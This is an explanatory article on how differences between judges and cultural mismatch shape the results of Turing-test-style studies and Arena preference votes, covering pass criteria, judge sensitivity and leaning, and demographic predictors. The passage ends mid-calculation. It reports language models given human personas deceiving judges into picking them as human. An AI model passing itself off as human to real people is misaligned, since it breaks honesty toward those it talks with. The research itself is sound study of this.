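# Differences between judges and cultural bias in tests of whether AI can pass as human

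## How the tests work and where the judge enters the result

In an indistinguishability test, people exchange messages with a hidden partner, or read what that partner wrote, and decide whether it is a person or a machine. Researchers use these tests to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can pass as human. In a preference test, people compare two answers from machines and say which is better. Developers use these tests to rank and train their systems. The systems in both kinds of test are mostly large language models, programs that produce text from patterns they learned in very large amounts of writing.

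Both kinds of test turn human verdicts into a score. The judge is the person who gives the verdict, and the witness is the human or machine being judged. The score depends on the judges as well as the machine, although people often read it as a fact about the machine alone. Two groups of judges can give the same machine different scores.

### The imitation game

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) introduced the test as a party game for three. An interrogator questions a man and a woman who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, then uses their typed answers to decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the judge instead questions one human and one machine and has to say which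 is the human. This is what people now usually mean by the Turing test.

In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game well enough that an "average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which player was which after five minutes of questioning. Some later writers turned this into a pass mark of fooling 30% of judges. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, treat the figure as a prediction separate from the test's criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes the same distinction and adds that the percentage and the time limit can be adjusted.

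Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, notes that Turing also left open the length of the game and the number of games. He suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. But he never said which population the "average interrogator" should represent, so anyone who runs the test has to choose one.

### Four formats

In a two-party test, the judge has one conversation with one witness and then says "human" or "machine". The screen usually looks like an ordinary messaging app. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gave judges five minutes. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game with over 1.5 million players that allowed two minutes per conversation and up to 100 characters per message.

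The main measure in this format is the pass rate, the share of games with a given witness in which the judge answers "human". In Jones and Bergen's test, it was 54% for GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and only 67% for real people. The other common measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Overall accuracy can hide a difference between the two kinds of witness. Players of *Human or Not?* were right in 68% of all games, but in 73% of games with a human partner and 60% with a bot.

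In 1952, Turing described a version of the two-party test in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden player. Proudfoot recounts that he also saw a weakness in it, because jurors afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a person might answer "machine" every time, without proper thought.

A three-party test removes that option. The judge talks with one human and one machine at the same time, usually on a split screen, and then has to pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, define the win rate as the share of games in which the judge picks the machine, and judge accuracy is the remaining share. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, had a win rate of 73% when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, so judges correctly picked the human in the other 27% of games.

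In the three-party test, a suspicious judge cannot call both witnesses machines, and compares the machine with an actual person instead of a general idea of people. But the result also depends on the human witness, because a dull or evasive one raises the machine's win rate whatever the machine does. In the Jones and Bergen experiments with a five-minute limit, each participant played four rounds as judge and four as human witness.

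In the third format, the judge reads a transcript of someone else's conversation with a witness and gives a verdict on that witness. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, call this a displaced test. Like a live two-party test, it yields a pass rate and an accuracy, but the reader cannot ask follow-up questions or notice how long a reply took. In their study, accuracy was 48.6% for readers and 64.8% for the judges who held the original conversations. Some of that gap may come from a difference in judge pools, the groups from which a study draws its judges, because the readers were students and the original judges were recruited through social media.

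Finished text is useful for studying judges because many people can judge exactly the same material, whereas no two live conversations are alike. In this case, about ten people read each transcript. Researchers can also show judges finished answers in pairs, one by a human and one by a machine, and ask which is which. The result is then the share of correct picks, as in a three-party test.

The fourth format, blind votes on AI answers, involves no human witness. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the best-known example, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes. In the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers, visitors could vote that the left answer was better, that the right answer was better, that the two were tied, or that both were bad. The models'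 names appear only after the vote.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, turns the votes into a score for each AI model, and the scores make up a public ranking. In this format, the judge supplies both the question and the verdict. A vote for "left is better" is based on comparing the two answers with each other, while a vote for "both are bad" is based on comparing them with the voter's own standard.

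### What counts as a pass

A machine usually passes if judges do no better than chance at identifying it. In a three-party test, a judge who guesses is right half the time, so the machine's win rate must not be reliably below 50%. But judges who guess would give any machine a win rate of about 50%, however poor it is. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their judges could catch a weak machine. ELIZA's win rate was 23%, which showed that they could.

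Some studies let judges abstain. In a Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The score is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. Here it comes to 0.03, where 0 means chance.

Two-party studies often carry the 50% mark over to the pass rate, where it is easier to meet. Judges generally call real people human more than half the time, so a 50% pass rate for the machine does not usually show that judges cannot tell it from people. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) raises a stricter alternative, under which judges must call the machine human as often as they do real people. In the 2024 figures above, GPT-4 meets the 50% mark but falls 13 points short of the stricter one.

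In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, a construct is the property a test is meant to measure. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a test result. Turing's intended construct was thinking, and whether a pass is valid evidence of thinking is still disputed.

A pass does not even show that the machine's text is just like human text. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond pass or fail* that judges may perform at chance either because the text contains no usable difference between human and machine or because they miss the differences that are there. In their material, a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy. Human judges, asked to pick the human answer out of each pair, did only slightly better than guessing.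 Judges who noticed more of these differences would have lowered the machine's score.

### How judges differ

An invented example shows the separate ways judges differ. A machine called Quill takes a two-party test in which four judges each have 20 conversations with Quill and 20 with human strangers.

| Judge | "Human" verdicts on 20 people | "Human" verdicts on Quill in 20 games | Right verdicts out of 40 |
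|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| Owen | 11 | 9 | 22 |
| Marta | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Idris | 10 | 1 | 29 |

Ruth and Owen differ in sensitivity, which is how well a judge tells humans from machines, whichever answer the judge leans towards. Both answer "human" 20 times out of 40, but Ruth gives that answer mostly to humans, while Owen's answers are close to chance. Quill's pass rate is 20% with Ruth and 45% with Owen, so a pool of judges like Owen would bring Quill close to a pass without any change in Quill.

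Marta and Idris differ in leaning, which is how readily a judge answers "human" or "machine". Marta says "human" 29 times and Idris 11 times, yet they get the same number right. The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 for a judge who cannot tell people from machines. It is about 1.6 for each of them and 1.7 for Ruth, so the three are nearly equal in skill. But Quill's pass rate is 50% with Marta and 5% with Idris. Quill passes with Marta if the pass mark is 50%, even though she can tell it from a person about as well as Ruth can.

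Consistency is whether a judge would give the same verdict on the same material again. Live conversations never repeat, so this example uses transcripts. Suppose Ruth and a fifth judge, Hana, each read 20 of Quill's transcripts and call 4 of them human. A month later they read the same 20 again. Ruth changes one verdict in each direction, and Hana changes three in each direction. Both still call 4 transcripts human, so the pass rate doesn't show that Hana's verdicts are much less consistent. A test with judges like Hana needs more verdicts to reach the same precision. A judge's standard can also shift steadily in one direction. Chen and colleagues found that the same Arena voters became more willing, month by month, to reject both answers from models that had not changed.

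The last difference is between groups of judges, and it affects some witnesses more than others. Suppose Quill plays a student from Dublin. Judges in Dublin and judges in Singapore meet the same human strangers, and both groups call them human in 15 games out of 20. Judges in Dublin call Quill human in only 4 games out of 20, because they notice that it can't name the bus to the campus. Judges in Singapore call it human in 12 out of 20. If the Singapore judges were simply more trusting, they would also have called the human strangers human more often. They do so only for Quill, so correcting for each group's general tendency to answer "human" won't remove the gap.

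Jones and Bergen's results fit this pattern. They ran their five-minute test with undergraduates in San Diego and again with paid participants from the recruitment site Prolific. With the same persona, Meta's model LLaMA-3.1 had a win rate of 45% among the students and 65% on Prolific, a gap of 19 points before rounding. For GPT-4.5 the gap was 6 points. This evidence is suggestive at most, because each pool also supplied its own human witnesses and the machines' instructions differed slightly between the two studies. Each figure is also based on 107 to 147 games, so chance alone could make the gaps this uneven.

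In a three-party test, a judge's readiness to answer "human" or "machine" doesn't affect the result, since the judge must label one witness human and the other machine. A judge can still have a habit of picking the left or the right witness, but this evens out if the machine's position is random. The format doesn't remove the other three differences.

### Odds and logits

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing gaps of this kind, because they run out of room near 0 and 100. Statisticians use odds instead. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds:

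logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has odds of 1, which is 0 logits. A probability of 80% has odds of 4, which is ln 4, or about 1.39 logits, and 20% is −1.39 logits. Adding 1.39 logits raises a witness's probability from 50% to 80%, but adding another 1.39 raises it only to 94%.

In common statistical models of judging, a more lenient judge adds the same number of logits to every witness, even though the percentages change by different amounts. The Dublin and Singapore results don't fit that pattern, because Quill rises from −1.39 logits in Dublin to 0.41 in Singapore, a gain of about 1.8, while the human strangers gain nothing.

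The Bradley-Terry model works on the same scale. Up to a choice of units, it sets the logit of the probability that model A beats model B to A's score minus B's score. A lead of 1.39 therefore predicts that A takes 80% of the votes that pick a winner, and a lead of 0 predicts an even split. Only differences between scores matter, so if every model on the list improved by the same amount, or every voter became harder to please, the predicted votes between any two models would not change.

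## Stating what a pass is meant to show

People use a pass to support at least three claims, and each needs different evidence. The deception claim is that this machine deceives this population now, which is what the owner of an online forum needs to know if they are worried about undercover chatbots. The humanlikeness claim is that the machine is humanlike in general, so that people anywhere would struggle to tell it from a person. The intelligence claim is that the machine is intelligent, or that it thinks. Turing used the two terms interchangeably, as do most philosophers who write about his test.

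Quill, the invented machine that plays a Dublin student, shows how the same results can fit one claim and conflict with another. If the pass mark is 50%, Quill passes with the judges in Singapore and fails with those in Dublin. Both results fit the deception claim, because that claim is always about a particular population. A tester who corrected for the difference between the groups would lose the information they wanted. But Quill can't be humanlike in general if it is easy to spot in Dublin. The intelligence claim has a similar problem, because Quill was the same in both cities. If it is intelligent in one, it is intelligent in the other, unless intelligence depends partly on who is judging.

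The deception claim is modest, but it has to specify the judges, the task and the instructions the model received. "GPT-4.5 fools people" leaves these out. Another team could check the claim that "in five-minute games, paid participants from Prolific picked GPT-4.5, playing a young introvert, over a real person more often than not." An average pass rate can also hide differences between judges. A rate of 50% could mean that the machine fools every judge half the time, or that it always fools the same half of the judges, in which case there is a particular group of people to warn.

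### The jury Turing wanted

In a BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said that the machine must fool a considerable proportion of a jury "who should not be expert about machines".

Scholars have offered two reasons for the condition. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland, who supposes that Turing wanted to exclude people whose training makes them better than average at the task. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, draws a different reason from Turing's remark in the same broadcast that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, they stop regarding the process as thinking and see only "unimaginative donkey work". An expert who can explain and predict what a machine does would then refuse to call it intelligent, however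 well it performed.

Copeland's reason for leaving out experts is about sensitivity, while Wheeler's is closer to leaning. Wheeler's reason fits the game less well, because the judge has to say which witness is human, not whether anything thinks. In a three-party test, an expert who believes that no machine could think must still pick one of the two witnesses, and expertise probably improves detection there. Leaving out experts therefore mostly makes the test easier for the machine.

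How much it matters whether experts are excluded as judges depends on what a pass is meant to show. A random sample of the public will contain a few experts, and a tester who makes a deception claim about the public has no reason to remove them. For the humanlikeness claim, experts' failure to detect the AI would be the strongest evidence, since Zhao and colleagues showed that text can contain differences that ordinary judges miss. For the intelligence claim, a tester who excludes the best-informed judges needs an argument that their knowledge distorts their verdicts, which Wheeler's reading provides but Copeland's does not.

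### Whether intelligence depends on the observer

Proudfoot distinguishes three views of how a pass could show intelligence. On the behaviourist view, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, a pass is evidence that the machine imitates, or even duplicates, the relevant features of a thinking human's brain. Both views treat the judge as a kind of measuring instrument, so on either view disagreement between judges is measurement error. Proudfoot's own view, the response-dependence view, gives the judge a larger role.

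A concept is response-dependent if the responses of certain observers help determine what it applies to. The usual example is red. On this view, a thing is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, Proudfoot (2022) argues that Turing thought of intelligence in the same way. Her main evidence is the last section of a report he wrote in 1948, called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

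Proudfoot's version of Turing's criterion is roughly that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a real imitation game with no limits on topic. By "average" she means not an expert on machines. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a machine that fails may still think. Requiring a real game excludes machines that are merely conceivable, such as one that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table.

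Critics object that a response-dependent definition makes intelligence subjective. Proudfoot replies that such definitions specify normal observers and normal conditions to keep out individual bias. The game also limits bias by hiding the machine and having the judge question both witnesses in parallel, so a tendency to see a mind in everything should affect the two equally over enough games. She also rejects the idea that Turing left the matter to social consensus, since he called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think.

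These safeguards deal with the quirks of individual judges, but they do much less about what a whole pool has in common. The judges in Dublin and Singapore can all be average interrogators in Proudfoot's sense, and averaging within each city does not remove the difference between the cities. A defender could reply that the machine must appear intelligent to average interrogators everywhere. That seems a reasonable fix, but then no single pool can establish the intelligence claim.

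Wheeler accepts that Turing's concept of intelligence was response-dependent but disagrees with Proudfoot about the kind of response-dependence. On the view he attributes to Proudfoot, being intelligent is just getting the right response from the right judges. Wheeler instead compares intelligence with water. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, and chemists later found that it was H2O. A liquid that looked and tasted the same but had a different composition would not be water. In the same way, he argues, the judges' verdict provisionally picks out some underlying kind of computation, and people could withdraw the verdict if the machine turned out to lack it.

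Wheeler's best argument concerns an expert who denies that a machine thinks when in fact it does. If the responses of average judges are all there is to intelligence, the expert is wrong simply because he disagrees with novices, and that looks like the wrong explanation. Wheeler also suspects that this view is circular, because judging whether something is intelligent takes intelligence, though he presents this as a threat to the view and not as a refutation.

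Nobody knows which kind of computation intelligence is, so a tester using Wheeler's version cannot check the verdict. But the version does change what a disagreement between pools of judges means. If there is an underlying fact, one pool can be right and the other wrong, and it is worth finding out why they differ.

### Unreliable judges

Hayes and Ford (1995) argue in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that the test is no longer a sensible goal for AI research. They object, in a passage Kabbach quotes, that Turing's conditions leave the judge unspecified, although success depends on how "clever, knowledgeable, and insightful" the judge is. They also argue that the game can't be measuring humanity, because one of the two players always ends up labelled "machine", so half the human population would fail.

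The argument about half the population rests on confusing a single game with a test. If two ordinary people played against each other many times, in front of many judges, the judges would pick each of them about half the time. An AI passes if it gets the same result when playing against a person.

The complaint about the judge is harder to dismiss. Kabbach answers that the "average interrogator" is best understood as the average of many people's verdicts. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ from judge to judge, not those the judges share. A jury of people like Owen, whose verdicts on Quill were close to chance, would pass almost any machine, and adding more such people would only increase the statistical confidence in that result. So Hayes and Ford are right about any result reported without a description of the judges. The remedy is to describe the judges and check that they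 can catch a weak machine, as Jones and Bergen did with ELIZA.

### Questions that need a human life

Even a skilled and attentive jury can share a standard that belongs to its own culture. French (1990) built an argument on this in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*. He accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test demands a great deal besides intelligence.

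French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers can't define flight, so they agree to certify any machine that they can't tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds would all fail this test, and perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. He thinks the Turing test has the same defect, and that passing it guarantees only "culturally-oriented human intelligence".

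French argued that a judge could identify the machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers draw on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. Before the game, the judge asks a group of people fifty to a hundred of these questions. For example, how plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10? How good is "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? How good are dry leaves as a hiding place? During the game, the judge puts the same questions to both witnesses and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the group's average. French held that a machine that had not experienced the world as people do would lose.

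He also spelled out an assumption that he thought Turing had left unstated. The judge, the human witness and the people in the poll all come from one culture, and the machine poses as a member of it. This closes a loophole in Turing's 1952 rules. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, those rules would let a machine dodge hard questions by posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local culture. The chatbot Eugene Goostman later did this by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

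Much of French's argument depends on that assumption. Suppose the people in the poll grew up with heaps of autumn leaves and the human witness grew up in Singapore, which has no autumn. The witness might rate dry leaves as a very bad hiding place, while a machine trained on English children's books gives the expected answer. The procedure identifies the witness whose answers are closest to the polled group's, which may not be the human.

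Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, disputed the claim that only experience could supply the answers. His program queried a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly", it counted how often a word beginning with "Flu" appeared within ten words of "actress", "accountant" or "bear", as a share of the pages that mentioned each. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated the name 1 for a glamorous actress, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 10 for a teddy bear. French had put the three in the same order. Turney fixed his queries in advance and allowed himself one try per question.

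The evidence is weak, since the rating for the actress comes from a single matching page and the one for the accountant from four. But the idea behind it has held up well. People's writing contains many of the associations that French thought a machine could get only by living, and language models that learned from text have since passed three-party tests. Those tests don't refute him completely, because the judges had no polled answers to compare with the machine's. On the point that matters most for the three claims, Turney agreed with French that the test measures humanlike intelligence, so a machine with a truly alien mind would fail it.

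### A shared idea of normal

Kabbach takes what French treated as an assumption and makes it a condition that a test has to meet before its result means anything. The argument starts with judges, who have no access to a general standard of human behaviour and so go by what seems normal to them. On a website for programmers, one user suggested a casual remark about September 11th as a test, because a human would get the reference. Another replied that 70% of the Earth's population would not. At a contest in 1991, judges repeatedly took a woman for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

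Human witnesses want the judge to recognise them as human, so they act as they think the judge expects a person to act. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who have run several such tests, advise human witnesses not to show that they know a lot. The machine therefore competes with people who are trying to seem ordinary and who may behave differently elsewhere.

To pass, the machine has to seem as normal to the average judge as the average human witness does. This is a single target only if judges and witnesses share one idea of normal; otherwise there are two. In Kabbach's extreme case, the judges know no English and the witnesses, human and machine, write only in English. The judges can only guess, so a machine passes whether it writes like the human witnesses or produces gibberish.

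A language barrier is easy to notice, but a milder mismatch can arise on any subject where the judge and the human witness belong to different subcultures. The judge in an open-ended test may raise any subject, so no organiser can match people on everything they might discuss. Kabbach concludes that a test can't be completely open-ended and also guarantee meaningful results.

When the judges' idea of normal differs from the way the human witnesses behave, a machine can fit that idea better than the humans do. Judges then pick it as the human far more than half the time. The machine has deceived them, but it is not indistinguishable from people, because the judges can tell the two apart and only mislabel them. GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% is a result of this kind. It is stronger evidence that the machine can deceive judges than a win rate of 50% would be, but weaker evidence that it behaves as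 people do.

The best reply to Kabbach is that no test comes with a guarantee, and that an organiser can reduce the mismatch and measure what is left. One way to measure it is to compare games in which the judge and the human witness come from the same group with games in which they don't. This answers Kabbach's strong conclusion, but mismatch can still bias the result. A judge who can't tell what is normal for a witness tends to guess, so a badly matched test can unintentionally favour the machine.

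Kabbach also thought language models were unlikely to pass consistently, because developers train them to be correct and exceptional while the test rewards ordinary, fallible behaviour. That forecast was wrong about models with a persona, but the reasoning helps explain why the persona matters, since instructing a model to write like a slangy young introvert makes it aim for ordinary behaviour.

### Passing as a member of a group

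The sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues used imitation games to study human groups before anyone ran them with large language models. In these games, an outsider tries to pass as a member of a community, and real members judge. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, the judges succeed when their ability to apply criteria that separate members from non-members exceeds the outsider's fluency. In one such study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found majority Finns hard to imitate.

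On this reading, a pass shows that the imitator can credibly act as a member of a particular social world, which people ordinarily learn to do by taking part in it for a long time. Good judging also has a social basis, because shared criteria develop only in an active group with a shared language. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when the judges come from a loose group with little in common than when they come from a close-knit one.

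This gives a tester a fourth option, a claim broader than the deception claim and narrower than the humanlikeness claim. The Finnish test, for instance, would support the claim that its model can pass as a Finnish adult among Finns, but would not show how well it passes elsewhere.

Defenders of the sociological reading argue that fluent talk is more than surface mimicry, because a person must know a lot to keep it up with insiders. This argument is more convincing for people than for machines, since a person who talks like a climber has usually spent time with climbers, while a language model may have picked up the talk from text. When Segersven and Arminen tested a model on rock climbers, it handled the slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

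When the imitator is a machine, judges also rely on their beliefs about what machines can do. If those beliefs are out of date, even a judge who knows the community well can misidentify the machine. A pass may then reflect those beliefs as much as the machine's grasp of the community.

### From verdicts to a decision

Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for checking whether a test supports what people want to conclude from it. The tester writes down every inference between the raw performance and the final use, and then looks for evidence for each one. Kane's usual chain has four inferences. Applied to judges, it looks like this:

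| Inference | What the tester infers | Evidence needed about the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The verdicts justify the score | They understood the question, judged what the witness wrote, can catch a weak machine and would mostly repeat their verdicts |
| Generalisation | Other judges and games of the same kind would give a similar score | How the study drew them, how much they differ and whether there were enough of them |
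| Extrapolation | The score holds outside the test, or reflects a broader property | Results from other judge pools, from experts and from people who don't suspect a machine |
| Decision | The score justifies some action | Results for each group that the action affects, and what each kind of mistake costs |

A broader claim depends on more inferences. The claim that a machine can deceive people depends mostly on generalisation from the judges tested to other people. Results from volunteers at one university support a claim about students at that university, and the tester needs further evidence to extend it to anyone else. The claim also requires some extrapolation from the test to other settings, because judges in a test know that a machine may be present and people on a forum may not.

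The claim that a machine is humanlike depends mainly on extrapolating from the test results. To support it, judge pools that differ in language, age and knowledge of AI have to give similar results, or the tester has to explain why they don't. Even if the pools agree, they could all be missing the same differences between the machine's text and human text, so it is also useful to compare the texts directly.

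Anyone who claims that a pass shows intelligence also needs a theory that connects being taken for a human with being intelligent. The behaviourist, inductive and response-dependence views are candidates, but collecting more verdicts from judges cannot show which of them is correct.

The decision can go wrong even when the other inferences are sound. Suppose a forum's operator runs a careful test, finds that members correctly identify Quill in 70% of games, and decides that posts by chatbots need no labels. But half the members tested were long-standing members, who were right in 90% of games, and half were new members, who were right in only 50%. The 70% average is accurate, but without labels, new members can identify Quill no better than by guessing.

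## Choosing the judges: age, gender, education and experience with AI

The forum's operator mistakenly averaged over two kinds of member who differed in how well they could spot Quill. To avoid this, a tester needs to know which attributes of judges affect their verdicts. Most researchers record age, gender, education and experience with AI because these are easy to ask about. So far, no effect of gender or education has been replicated in a second sample. Age predicted accuracy in one test but not in the others. Experience with AI made a very large difference when people judged articles, but a small or inconsistent one when they judged conversations. Most of these studies were too small to detect a moderate difference, so a finding of "no effect" is often very weak evidence that the attribute doesn't matter.

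### The same test with two judge pools

Jones and Bergen's three-party test, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in 2026, provides the clearest evidence that the choice of judges matters. One pool of participants was 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit and were 21 years old on average. The other was 158 paid workers from Prolific, who were 39 on average.

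Each judge played four games, each against a different machine. One was a weak control, either ELIZA or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another was GPT-4.5 or LLaMA-3.1, told little more than that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. The other two were GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 playing the slangy young introvert.

| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
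| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1, minimal instructions | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal instructions | 17% | 25% |

The students did better than the Prolific workers against every machine. Over all games, the students correctly picked the human 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the workers, although both groups faced almost the same mix of machines. A constant student advantage of about 0.6 on the logit scale would fit all six rows to within chance variation, so the students seem to have been more accurate in general, rather than especially good at spotting LLaMA.

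UC San Diego's announcement of the results, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, describes the students as slightly better, but the difference was large enough to change which models pass. With minimal instructions, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA both had win rates clearly below 50% among the students, so a team that had used only students would have reported that these models fail without a persona. On Prolific, neither win rate was significantly below 50%, and a team that had used only those judges could have reported that both models pass.

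Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could rely on common ground, such as the latest slang or where to eat on campus. That is plausible, but the students may also have tried harder, or their human witnesses, who were fellow students, may have seemed more obviously human than those on Prolific.

Prolific workers also more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, while students more often set logic and maths problems. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the students were more accurate with all but one of the question types that Jones and Bergen compared.

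### Predictors that did not replicate

Students averaged 21 years old and Prolific workers 39, but the survey that participants filled in after their games is evidence that age alone did not cause the 14-point gap in accuracy between them. Age did not predict accuracy within either pool. That means little for the students, who were nearly all within a few years of each other, but ages on Prolific varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12 years. If age alone had caused the gap, older Prolific workers should have done noticeably worse than younger ones.

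Some other answers predicted accuracy in one pool but not the other. Gender, the number of games a judge had completed and how intelligent the judge thought AI was had significant effects on Prolific, but not among the students. Judges' estimates of their own accuracy were related to their actual accuracy only among the students. Education, knowledge of how language models work and frequency of chatbot use did not predict accuracy in either pool.

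Researchers should expect a few isolated effects from a long survey. If they test ten attributes in two pools at the usual 5% threshold, they will find one "significant" effect on average even if no attribute matters. Four such effects are more than chance would produce on average, but an effect that matters in general should appear more than once.

Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 new Prolific workers, in which every game lasted the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, almost three times as many as before, and judges still could not reliably pick the human over either model with a persona. No demographic attribute predicted accuracy, so the gender effect from the first Prolific study did not recur even with judges from the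 same recruitment site.

### Two earlier tests with two different answers

The same researchers had already looked for such effects in two-party tests and found one each time. In the 2023 test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, volunteers from social media played on a public website. Judges who said they knew more about language models were more accurate (p = 0.012). Age, gender, education and frequency of chatbot use made no detectable difference.

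In 2024, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific, about 400 of whom served as judges and played one game each. This time, knowledge of language models made no detectable difference, and older judges were less accurate (p = 0.025). Gender, education and chatbot use again did not predict accuracy.

Neither effect is strongly supported. Both studies tested five attributes, and the simplest correction for that many tests requires a p-value below 0.01. One result narrowly misses that threshold and the other clearly misses it. The knowledge effect could still be real for the 2023 volunteers. People who come to a Turing test website from social media may include more enthusiasts than a paid sample does, and knowledge may have been more useful against the weaker machines of that year. But a tester in 2026 shouldn't assume that people who say they understand language models will judge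 better.

### Does experience explain the age effect?

Jones and Bergen suggested that younger people may be harder to fool because they have had more experience with new technology. If so, age would be a stand-in for that experience, and a tester could balance judges by experience instead of age.

Predicting accuracy from age and experience together would directly test whether experience explains why older people were less accurate. If it does, the age effect should shrink towards zero once experience is in the model. Experience with AI is an unlikely explanation, because neither chatbot use nor knowledge of language models predicted accuracy in the 2024 sample. Broader exposure to technology, such as years of chatting online with strangers, could still explain the age effect, but the survey did not measure it.

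Another explanation seems at least as good. The machine played a young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes, and older judges may know less about how young people write in chats. If so, they would do better against a machine that played a pensioner. A tester could check this by giving the same model personas of different ages.

The other explanation is that older judges leaned towards answering "human". About three quarters of the judges in 2024 met a machine, so a group that leaned this way would have been wrong more often. A judge who calls 67% of people and 42% of machines human is right in 60% of games when there are three machines to every person. A judge with the same sensitivity who leaned further towards "human" might call 77% of people and 54% of machines human, and would be right in only 54% of games. The older judges may therefore have been just as good as younger ones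 at telling people from machines. Leaning has no such effect in a three-party test, and Jones and Bergen found no age effect there.

For now, nobody has shown that experience explains the age effect, and it isn't clear that there is an age effect to explain.

### More null results on gender, education and age

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, has the largest set of judges, with 1,916 people giving 72,191 verdicts on finished responses from six tasks. Three tasks used language (image captions, word associations and conversations), and three used vision (naming the main colour of an image, listing the objects in it and moving the eyes across it). Judges saw one response at a time and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

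Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or education in any of the language tasks, and no major differences in the vision tasks. They also write that age had little impact, but most of their judges were about the same age, so they did not analyse age groups separately and their study can't show whether age matters.

Another limit is that judges found these tasks very hard. Averaged over human and machine responses, they were right 57% of the time for captions, 53% for word associations and 57% for conversations. When nearly everyone scores close to chance, one group can't do much better than another. Women and men might differ on a task that some people can do well, but this kind of data would not reveal it.

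Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, also looked for effects of age and gender and found none that were statistically significant. They compared a two-minute conversation with one partner and a five-minute version in which the judge talked with a human and a machine together. Each version used a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with and without instructions to act human.

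These results are very weak evidence of no difference, because each condition had only 29 to 41 judges. If 41 judges split about evenly into men and women, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is nearly 30 percentage points either way. In the two-minute version, the partner was always a machine, so a judge who answered "machine" every time would have scored perfectly. Accuracy in that version therefore reflects a judge's tendency to answer "machine" as much as the ability to tell machines from people.

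Rahimov and colleagues conclude that age and experience with AI influence how well people tell humans from machines, although their tests found no effect of age. One of their tables lists accuracies of 48% for younger judges and 47% for older ones in a condition where 27 of 29 judges were right, so these figures can't be the percentage of each age group that answered correctly.

### How many verdicts it takes to find a difference

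Suppose that one group of judges is right 60% of the time and another 65%. A gap of five points is large enough to matter, because it could move a machine from a clear fail to a borderline result. The number of independent verdicts that a tester needs from each group to detect the gap is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means that the study would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With 0.60 and 0.65, the formula gives

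n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

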